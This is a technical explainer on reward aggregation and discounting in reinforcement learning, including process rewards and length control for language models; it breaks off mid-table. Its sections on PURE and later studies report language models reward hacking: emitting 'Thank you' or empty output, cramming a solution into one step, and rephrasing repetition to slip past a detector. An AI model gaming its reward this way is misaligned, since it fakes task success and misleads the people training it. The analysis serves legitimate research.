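| Model | Score of a clip | Two steps towards the goal, or away | Coffee first, or office first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum of rewards | −2, −2 | Always equal |
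| Regret | Regret with the sign reversed | 0, −4 | Always equal |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of rewards plus estimated final value | −5, −9 | Always equal |

Suppose 90% of people prefer the clip with coffee first. Each model still predicts 50% whatever rewards it learns, so more comparisons of these two clips wouldn't help. The agent trained on the result may visit the office first, and the learned reward would score that order no lower.

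With slightly different clips, the program may fit the choices with the wrong rewards. Suppose both clips stop one step earlier, so the coffee-first clip ends in the office and the other ends at the machine. The coffee-first clip now contains a move from the machine to the hall where the other has a move from the office to the hall. To predict 90% under the sum model, the rewards for these two moves must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If training starts with all rewards at zero, it moves these two equally far in opposite directions, to about 1.1 and −1.1. The robot can then earn 1.1 every second step by walking back and forth between the machine and the hall. Under the bootstrapped return, the program could fit the same choices by assigning a higher value to ending in the office. That avoids the loop but also leaves the preferred order out of the reward.

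All three models could represent the preference if the state included the coffee bit, because a reward for entering the office with coffee would then apply to only one of the clips. But designers ask for comparisons because they can't write the reward themselves, so they may not know which bit to add.

A reward model could instead keep a memory as it reads each clip from start to finish, and reward each step by the change in the clip's score, much as RUDDER does with predicted returns. Such a model could represent a preference for coffee first, or for the improving sequences that many of Loewenstein and Prelec's participants chose. The agent would need access to the same memory, or it would have the same problem as the robot that can't see its coffee bit.

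The clips also have to contain the relevant history. If a clip starts after the robot has picked up the coffee, it may not contain enough information for the viewer or the reward model to determine whether the delivery is genuine. If the errand takes a minute but each clip lasts two seconds, no clip shows both the pickup and the delivery, so even a reward model with a perfect memory cannot learn their order from the clips.

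## Replacing the sum with another rule

A designer can also keep the same rewards and change the rule that combines them. Suppose the parcel robot can work one of three shifts, each with three rewards.

| Rewards | Sum | Minimum | Maximum | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10.9 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |

The third shift has the highest sum, the first has the highest minimum, and the second has the highest maximum. The range is the largest reward minus the smallest, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both measure how uneven the rewards are, so a designer would normally want them low, which favours the first shift.

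Each rule suits some tasks. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions drug discovery as a task for the maximum, since only the best compound matters, and network routing as a task for the minimum, since the weakest link limits the whole route.

### Rules that depend on order

None of the numbers in the table depends on the order of the rewards in a shift. The rewards 3, 1 and 2 have a minimum of 1, a maximum of 3, a range of 2 and a variance of 0.67 in all six orders. Three other rules do depend on it. The discounted maximum multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay and takes the largest result. Another rule counts only the last reward. The third, the largest fall from a peak, is the biggest drop from any reward to a later one, which a designer would want to keep small.

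| Order | Discounted maximum, γ = 0.9 | Last reward | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2.70 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2.70 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2.43 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.43 | 3 | 0 |

The discounted maximum favours getting the largest reward early, and the last-reward rule favours getting it late. Only the largest-fall rule ranks the steadily improving sequence 1, 2, 3 above all the others. But it gives 0, 0, 0 the same perfect score, so it would have to be combined with a rule that scores larger rewards higher.

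Changing the rule therefore doesn't by itself make the order of rewards matter. If the designer wants the medicine delivered before the large parcel, the minimum and the maximum help no more than the undiscounted sum.

Discounting can also have odd effects when another rule replaces the sum. Suppose a robot is scored by its smallest discounted reward and receives a reward of 1 at each of 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, its score is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, because discounting shrinks the last reward most. If the robot could end its shift after one step, it would score 1.

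### Replacing the addition in the recursion

Tang and colleagues work backwards from the last step, as the recursion for the discounted return does, so for the rewards 3, 1, 2, the calculation begins with the 2. But they let the designer choose the starting value and the update that brings in each earlier reward. Some rules track several numbers and turn them into a single result at the end.

| Rule and numbers tracked | Start | After the 2 | After the 1 | After the 3 | Result |
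|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Minimum | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.9 | −∞ | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean (count, sum) | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 6 | 6/3 = 2 |
| Variance (count, sum, sum of squares) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 6, 14 | 14/3 − 2² = 0.67 |

Write τ(s) for the numbers tracked from state s onward, and r ▷ τ for the update that adds a reward r in front. If the policy and the environment involve no chance, the Bellman equation becomes

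τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′)

where s′ is the next state. The final calculation then turns τ(s) into a value. This form also gives a simple test for order. If a ▷ (b ▷ τ) always equals b ▷ (a ▷ τ), swapping neighbouring rewards has no effect and the rule is order-insensitive. The minimum passes, since both sides are the smallest of a, b and τ. The discounted maximum fails, because one side discounts b and the other discounts a.

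Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution if every update brings any two different estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The discounted maximum does this when γ is below 1, but the plain maximum doesn't. Suppose the robot moves back and forth forever between two states that give no reward, and its initial estimate for both is 5. With the plain maximum, each update gives max(0, 5) = 5, so the estimates stay at 5 even though the correct value is 0. With γ = 0.9, they fall to 4.5, then 4.05, and approach 0.

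Choosing actions by such a recursion also requires that a better future never makes the overall result worse. The minimum meets this condition when nothing is random, because raising the lowest later reward can't lower the lowest reward overall. The variance doesn't meet it, because the best continuation depends on an earlier reward that the state may not record. For example, the variance is lowest if a reward of 3 is followed by another 3, and a reward of 1 by another 1.

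Randomness adds another difficulty. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so an ordinary agent can store one average for each state. One average isn't enough for the minimum. If two independent rewards are each 0 or 2 with equal probability, both average 1, but their minimum averages 0.5. Tang and colleagues describe a version that tracks a probability distribution for each state, but leave a full study of its convergence to future work.

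Tang and colleagues tested several rules in simulation. In a small grid where every step had a cost, an agent trained on the discounted maximum took short routes and ignored the costs along the way. In a spacecraft-landing task, the ordinary discounted sum produced smooth descents. The discounted maximum made the agent use its engines aggressively and land hard more often, while the minimum made it cautious. When the rule was the discounted sum minus the variance, the spacecraft stayed in the air until the mission ended. Tang and colleagues explain that a good landing brings a large reward and a crash a large penalty. Both raise the variance, so the rule gave the agent a reason to avoid either outcome.

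In the most practical test, the agent divided its money among 11 sectors of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The Sharpe ratio divides the average gain by its standard deviation, so it favours steady growth. Over five random seeds, the agent's Sharpe ratio averaged 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so the agent's lead over the better earlier method is only slightly larger than the standard error of that lead.

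The method cannot use rules such as the median, which no program can calculate exactly from a fixed number of running totals. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable rule may take as much insight as designing a reward.

### Carrying a summary of past rewards

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, leave the learning algorithm unchanged and convert the task instead. After each step, their program applies the chosen rule f to all the rewards so far and pays the agent the change since the previous step:

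new reward at step t = f(r₁, …, rₜ) − f(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

These changes add up to the final result, so an agent that maximises their sum also maximises f. Bowling and colleagues used the same subtraction to turn the utility of a history into rewards.

To score a sequence by its minimum, the rewards can be changed so that they add up to the lowest original reward. The first reward stays the same, and each later reward r becomes min(0, r − h), where h is the lowest original reward before it. The rewards 3, 1, 2 become 3, −2, 0, and 1, 2, 3 become 1, 0, 0, so both sequences add up to 1. This method requires an undiscounted sum. At γ = 0.9, the two sequences would score 1.2 and 1, so the agent would gain by postponing its worst step.

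The agent has to observe h, so this is a form of state augmentation. The minimum requires one extra number, and the Sharpe ratio requires three: the average reward so far, the average squared reward and the number of steps.

A two-step example shows why the summary matters. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe option that earns 0 and a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent's score is the lower of the two rewards.

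| Policy | Average score after a 1 | Average score after a −1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Always gamble | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.20 |
| Gamble only after a 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 |

After a first reward of −1, winning the gamble can't raise the minimum, so gambling adds risk with no possible benefit. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't follow the best policy. Nägele and colleagues show that an earlier method without the summary learns to always play safe.

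They also tested the conversion on larger tasks. In a spacecraft-landing simulation, they penalised the agent for its highest speed. This agent consistently found better trade-offs between speed and the other landing goals than one penalised for its squared speed at every step. In the investment task, training directly on the Sharpe ratio instead of the usual approximation raised the ratio from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years. In the test years the two methods scored 0.51 and 0.53, so the agent had only fitted its training data more closely.

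In another group of tasks, the agent searches for the best design by making successive changes. Its score is the highest running total reached at any point, so it keeps credit for the best design it found even if it later makes the design worse. This is the only rule in the study that depends on the order of rewards. Changes worth 3 and then −2 score 3, but the same changes in reverse order score 1.

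The rule lets an agent accept a temporary setback without losing credit for earlier progress, and the agent no longer has to learn when to stop. When simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent trained on the ordinary sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as one trained on the new rule. Across ten quantum error correction tasks, the new rule made almost no difference in five and improved a combined measure of learning speed and final performance in the other five, by between 3% and 62% on average. In searches of several hundred steps, however, learning started slowly, perhaps because an untrained agent rarely improves on its starting design and so receives almost no reward.

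A summary can also record the discounted return so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call this number the stock in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). After each reward r, the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. An agent with the stock in its state can pursue goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns, such as avoiding very bad outcomes or keeping the return near a target. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could achieve various specified scores. The agent still combines rewards in a discounted sum, so their order makes no difference when γ = 1.

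### Step-by-step rewards for language models

The most detailed test of the minimum comes from training language models to solve mathematical problems. A model usually writes out its reasoning in steps before giving an answer. If a program can compare the answer with a known solution, training can use a verifiable reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is an outcome reward, so it doesn't indicate which step went wrong. A process reward model is a separate neural network that scores each step, and it doesn't need the known solution to do this.

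Training may produce text that scores well without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. Summing the step scores makes it easier because each extra step that scores above zero raises the total, as with the bicycle's repeatable bonuses. Suppose a sound three-step solution scores 0.9 at every step, for a total of 2.7. Ten vague remarks about how to approach the problem might score 0.5 each, for a total of 5, without reaching an answer. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum favours the solution, with 0.9 compared with 0.5.

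In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum step reward instead. Developers already used the minimum to select the best of several finished solutions, reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step.

PURE applies the minimum by changing the scores before an ordinary algorithm adds them up. If step i has score rᵢ, its new reward is

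rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

The fraction is a softmax weight. The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the lowest score. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets 0, so the new rewards add up to the minimum.

The credit for a step is the sum of the new rewards from that step onward, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The table shows these credits for an example from Cheng and colleagues' training data. The model planned its approach in steps 1 to 3, attempted the solution in steps 4 to 9, with its first mistake at step 5, and got a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues give the credits for the sum and for T = 1. The other two columns follow from the formula.

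| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit at T = 1 | Credit at T = 0.1 | Credit under the exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
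| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Under the sum, only the three planning steps receive positive credit. Training therefore makes planning more likely, even though this response failed, and makes attempts at a solution less likely. Under the minimum, all the credit is negative or zero.

Credit stops after step 7 because that step sets the minimum, so improving step 8 or 9 wouldn't change the result. The minimum also counts against the earlier steps because they led the model to step 7, so even a sound step loses credit if a bad one follows. Tang and colleagues' recursion would instead give step 8 the minimum of the scores still to come, −0.32.

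The position of the worst step thus determines which steps get credit, but rearranging the nine scores would not change the number that PURE maximises, whether that is the minimum or its softmax version.

### What changed when the minimum replaced the sum

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They then used about 8,000 math problems to train three base models from the Qwen2.5 family. One version of each model used only process rewards, another used only verifiable rewards, and a third used process rewards for every problem and verifiable rewards for a tenth of them. The table gives the average accuracy of each version's best checkpoint on five benchmarks.

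| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Process rewards plus 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Process rewards alone performed about as well as verifiable rewards. On one benchmark, MATH-500, the versions with process rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The overall saving is smaller, since someone has to label the solutions, train the process reward model and run it on every response.

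The 53.3% result depends heavily on one of the five benchmarks. The combined version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5% on AMC23, compared with 60% for verifiable rewards alone. That difference accounts for nine tenths of its five-point lead in the average. On AIME24, the combined version scored lower, 20% to 23.3%.

The difference between the sum and the minimum was much larger. With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. With the minimum, both versions stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

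This is good evidence that the sum caused the early collapse, because the process reward model and the base model did not change. But changing the rule affected both the direction and the size of the credit. In the nine-step example, the sum's credits range from −1.24 to 2.54, while those at T = 1 range from −0.32 to −0.05. Cheng and colleagues give the narrower range as one reason for the greater stability. Testing the sum with its credits scaled down to a similar range would help separate the two effects.

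The exact minimum may not be the best choice either. In a shorter comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% at T = 0.1, but 42.8% both at T = 0.01, which is closer to the minimum, and at T = 1. The five benchmark scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those in the main results for process rewards alone, although the comparison is supposed to include verifiable rewards, so one of the two sets may be mislabelled.

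### Reward hacking under the minimum

Reward hacking returned later in every experiment that used only process rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it appeared at step 270, when process rewards rose while the proportion of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without access to later ones. It therefore gave these outputs high scores even though no solution followed.

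The minimum also encourages the model to write too few steps, whereas the sum encourages it to pad the response with steps that score well. Adding a step can never raise the minimum and might lower it. If every step independently has a 95% chance of a good score, a one-step response avoids a bad score 95% of the time, but a ten-step response does so only 60% of the time.

Another form of hacking came from the baseline. At each step, an early version subtracted the other responses' average score per step, so a response with more steps lost more. For example, if that average is 0.05 and two responses each have a total of 0.4, the first step gets a credit of 0.35 in a one-step response but −0.1 in a ten-step response. The model learned to put its entire solution into one very long step. Calculating the baseline for each token (a word or part of a word) removed this incentive.

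Using verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems reduced reward hacking, but training could still collapse. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. Marking responses as wrong when repetition was detected didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words.

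Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is unavoidable when training relies only on process rewards, and that changes to the algorithm can only delay it. This limits their claim that summing is the main cause. Summing explains why training failed at step 25 instead of step 270, but replacing the sum didn't remove the flaws in the scores.

### Later tests and rival explanations

Two reviews, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), repeat the explanation that a sum lets high-scoring steps make up for wrong or useless ones. Experiments with other process reward models make this less clear.

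Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's code and the same three base models with two new process reward models. Both reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same solutions, but one used human labels for the steps and the other used a language model's own estimates of which steps were right. All runs used PURE's approximation of the minimum. The table shows the results with process rewards alone.

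| Base model | Scores learned from human labels | Scores learned without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 training steps | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred steps | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking before training ended | Hacking before training ended |

These runs all used the minimum, and whether training of the two mathematical models collapsed depended on the choice of process reward model. The collapse within 50 steps came almost as early as the one Cheng and colleagues saw with the sum. The successful runs weaken Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that hacking is unavoidable, although they might have failed with longer training. Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully understand why their unlabelled version was more robust. They didn't repeat the comparison between the minimum and the sum, so their study neither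 confirms nor refutes Cheng and colleagues' result.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sum but avoids the incentive to add steps. It trains a network to estimate h, the probability that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The step's reward is ln(1 − h), which is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. If h is 0.1 at each of three steps, the rewards add up to 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32. This is the logarithm of 0.9³ = 0.73, the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct.

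Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, but the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy requires the end state to have a potential of 0. In their method, its potential is the estimated log-probability of success. That potential is the whole objective, so the method depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B without verifiable rewards, this method beat PURE on five of six benchmarks and averaged 48.5% to PURE's 42.2%. Two other process reward models led to long, repetitive responses and falling accuracy, but the new one did not. This suggests that a sum can work if the rewards for additional steps can't be positive and the network learns to connect each step with the final outcome. The method differs from PURE in both its process reward model and its rule, so the comparison can't determine how much each contributes.

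Reward hacking also occurs with process rewards that don't just add up step scores. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model received a process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to instruct the scoring program to check for repetition first.

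*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent that edits videos with software tools. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process rewards to zero between training updates 20 and 30, leaving only the outcome reward. The agent then scored an average of 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on the outcome reward alone. The early process rewards therefore made little measurable difference on these tasks.

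*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites 2025 research in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when their rewards were random or incorrect, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Two of PURE's three base models are Qwen2.5-Math models, so part of their improvement in accuracy may have little to do with the quality of the process rewards. This effect doesn't explain why the same base model collapsed under the sum and improved under the minimum, but that result may not hold for other model families.

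## Discounting in the training of language models

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training programs for language models use γ = 1 and that the alternatives remain largely unexplored. In some of the few experiments with a lower γ, the model kept its accuracy and wrote shorter responses, but in others it began to fail at tasks that a model trained without discounting could complete.

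### One reward at the end

A language model writes one token at a time. In the usual formulation, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. If the only reward is a verifiable one for the final answer, the undiscounted return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average return is the model's accuracy.

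Every response ends, so the sum of its rewards is finite without discounting. A γ below 1 would make the return depend on length, because the return for a correct response of T tokens would be γ^(T−1).

| γ per token | Correct answer after 200 tokens | Correct answer after 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |

At γ = 0.99, a common choice in other tasks, a long correct solution is worth almost nothing.

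At γ = 1, the model, like the robot in the maze, gets no extra reward for finishing sooner. If longer reasoning raises accuracy, its responses may keep growing. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' responses grew longer until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy then fell because those responses never reached an answer.

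Developers usually control response length through the reward and leave γ at 1. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to responses above a token limit and lowers the limit as training proceeds, and another that subtracts a penalty for the excess tokens. They suggest that discounting could control length without a separate penalty.

### Accuracy first, brevity second

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* derives conditions under which discounting shortens responses without reducing accuracy. With discount factor γ, a correct response of T tokens earns a return of γ^(T−1), and a wrong response earns nothing. The expected return of a policy that answers correctly with probability p is therefore p times the average of γ^(T−1) over its correct responses.

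Write γ as 1 − ε. For small ε, (1 − ε)ⁿ is approximately 1 − nε, because the remaining terms contain ε² or higher powers. With n = T − 1, averaging over the correct responses gives

expected return ≈ p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

The error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the maximum response length in tokens. For responses of up to 2,048 tokens, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only if γ is at least about 0.99993.

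As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks to zero, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length. If two policies are equally accurate, the one with shorter correct responses has the higher return.

The paper looks for Blackwell-optimal policies within a limited set, such as the policies a particular network can represent. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it stays optimal within the set for every γ close enough to 1. The paper proves that such a policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest correct responses on average.

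Such a policy exists whenever the set is finite. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, so unless the returns are always equal, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest such value below 1 across all pairs, the order of the policies does not change, so the policy that is best there stays best as γ rises to 1.

The paper illustrates the threshold with three policies. With the parameters used here, the quick policy answers after two steps and is right 90% of the time. The careful policy is always right and takes three steps with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2. The slow policy is also always right but takes three or four steps with equal probability.

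| Policy | Return | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9γ | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| Careful | 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³ | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
| Slow | 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.770 |

Without discounting, the careful and slow policies tie. With any γ below 1, the careful policy beats the slow one. It also beats the quick policy when 0.8γ + 0.2γ² is greater than 0.9, which means γ above about 0.915. Below that value, the agent does best with the quick policy, giving up a tenth of its accuracy to save a step or two. The approximate formula gives a threshold of 0.923.

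The formula also shows how much lost accuracy shorter responses can offset. Shortening correct responses by d tokens raises the return by about p(1−γ)d. For a model with 91% accuracy and γ = 0.9999, saving 48 tokens raises the return by 0.0044, which offsets a loss of up to 0.44 percentage points of accuracy. At γ = 0.99999, the same saving offsets a tenth of that.

The theorem doesn't determine the right γ for a real model. The paper derives a general upper bound on the threshold, but the bound depends on the number of states, and a language model has a state for every possible unfinished text. This puts the bound too close to 1 to give practical guidance. The proof also needs a finite set of policies, but a network with adjustable weights can represent infinitely many. The paper gets a finite set by considering models that always output their most likely token, which is also how it runs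 its own models in tests. But during training the model samples tokens at random, so the theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### A cost for every token

A developer could keep γ at 1 and subtract a small cost for each token. The paper treats this as equivalent to discounting, citing a textbook. For a correct response with n tokens before the last one, the connection is exact:

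γⁿ = 1 − (1−γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

Discounting therefore works like giving a full reward of 1 and subtracting a penalty for each token, which starts at 1 − γ and shrinks slightly from one token to the next. At γ = 0.9999, a correct response with n = 200 receives 0.9802, compared with 0.9800 under a constant penalty of 0.0001 per token.

Discounting and a per-token penalty differ on wrong answers. A wrong answer has a discounted return of 0 at any length, but a per-token penalty makes a long wrong answer worse than a short one. Suppose a model is stuck on a hard problem, and 2,000 more tokens would give it a 10% chance of solving it. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, continuing adds a penalty of 0.2 for an expected reward of 0.1, so the model should give up. With discounting at γ = 0.9999, continuing has an expected return of about 0.08, compared with 0 for giving up, so the model should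 continue.

This difference disappears if the penalty per token is small enough. At 0.00001 per token, the extra attempt reduces the reward by only 0.02 and is worth making under both methods. The paper therefore suggests that several existing length penalties also put accuracy first and length second when the penalty is small. Among equally accurate models, though, a per-token penalty still favours the one that gives up sooner on problems it can't solve, while the length of failed attempts makes no difference under discounting.

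### Shorter solutions to mathematics problems

In the paper's experiments, each response's score is γᴷ times the reward for correctness, plus an undiscounted reward for correct formatting, where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning part only. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on one benchmark by about half a point to a point. The model then sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer, for example by dropping zeros from a long number.

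The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, giving every token in a response the same credit.

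The division can give a small discount a large effect. Suppose a group contains two correct responses, one with 100 reasoning tokens and one with 200. At γ = 0.9999 their scores are 0.990 and 0.980, which become +1 and −1, the same values a correct and a wrong response would get. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO in this form therefore favours shorter responses as strongly as it favours correct ones in other groups, however close γ is to 1. The formatting reward can weaken this effect. The theorem doesn't cover the effect because it concerns average returns.

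The paper takes two precautions against shortening responses too much. During training, a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself, so that it doesn't suddenly learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The paper also tests several values of γ and, among those whose training accuracy at least matches that of the undiscounted run, selects the one with the shortest responses. It doesn't list the selected values, so they can't be compared directly with the γ in other studies.

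The two smaller models were trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or on the harder MATH set. The two larger models were trained on another dataset and tested on four different benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ below 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
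| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
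| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter in every row. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH changed by less than 0.3 points, averaged over three training runs with ten evaluations each. On OLYMPIAD, Phi-4 lost 1.2 points and Qwen2.5 14B lost 0.4.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable γ preserves the best accuracy, so it does not explain the gains of about ten points on AMC 2023. AMC and AIME have a few dozen problems each, so chance has a large effect on the scores. The discounted runs also sometimes sampled more responses per question so that both methods would train on a similar number of tokens, but extra attempts can help a model learn.

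A separate test with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K varied γ directly. Lower values consistently shortened the responses, but accuracy could fall when γ was too low, as in the three-policy example.

### Guessing games and GRPO

An agent that plays a game or uses software tools writes a response, receives a result and then writes another response. Each exchange is a turn, and γ can apply once per turn instead of once per token.

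Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, tested the effect of discounting in a game in which the agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, it learns whether the number is larger or smaller. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with several discount factors, and lower values led to fewer turns. The number of turns approached log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues treat as the optimum. The agent can reach it only by binary search, guessing near the middle of the remaining range each time.

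The incentive can be seen in a simplified version of the game, where the agent earns 1 for the correct guess and nothing for any other guess. Guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on takes 25.5 turns on average, while binary search takes 4.9 on average and never more than six. At γ = 1, both strategies return 1, provided the game allows enough turns. At γ = 0.9, guessing in order returns 0.20 on average and binary search returns 0.67. Discounting does not reduce accuracy here, because the fastest strategy is also certain to succeed.

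Liu and colleagues used REINFORCE for this experiment and calculated a separate discounted return for each turn. They subtracted the average return over all turns in the training batch and divided by the standard deviation. They argue that GRPO is incompatible with the incentive created by γ below 1. GRPO would have to sample several continuations at every turn to compare alternatives, so the number of samples would grow exponentially with the number of turns. Developers avoid this by treating the whole interaction as a single action with a single reward, which leaves no later steps to discount and makes γ effectively 1. Liu and colleagues add that developers who use GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns instead to make agents efficient.

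The mathematics experiments could use discounting with GRPO because GRPO needs only one number per response, and that number was the correctness reward already multiplied by γᴷ. A developer could likewise multiply the reward for a game by γ once for each turn. GRPO would then favour shorter games, although it would still give every turn in a game equal credit. GRPO is therefore incompatible only with separate discounted returns for each turn, and Liu and colleagues' broader claim about the incentive for speed goes too far.

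### When fewer turns mean fewer finished tasks

*ProCredit* found that discounting substantially reduced performance in AppWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent completes everyday tasks in several apps. One example task is to set a wake-up alarm to a new time and switch off the other alarms. The method reruns the task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each newly passed check. These rewards add up to 0.5 for a finished task, and success at the end earns another 1.

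The credit for each turn has two parts. The first compares the attempt's total undiscounted score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The second is the return from that turn onward, discounted by γ, minus the average of these returns over all turns in all attempts at the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Size of Qwen3.5 model | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
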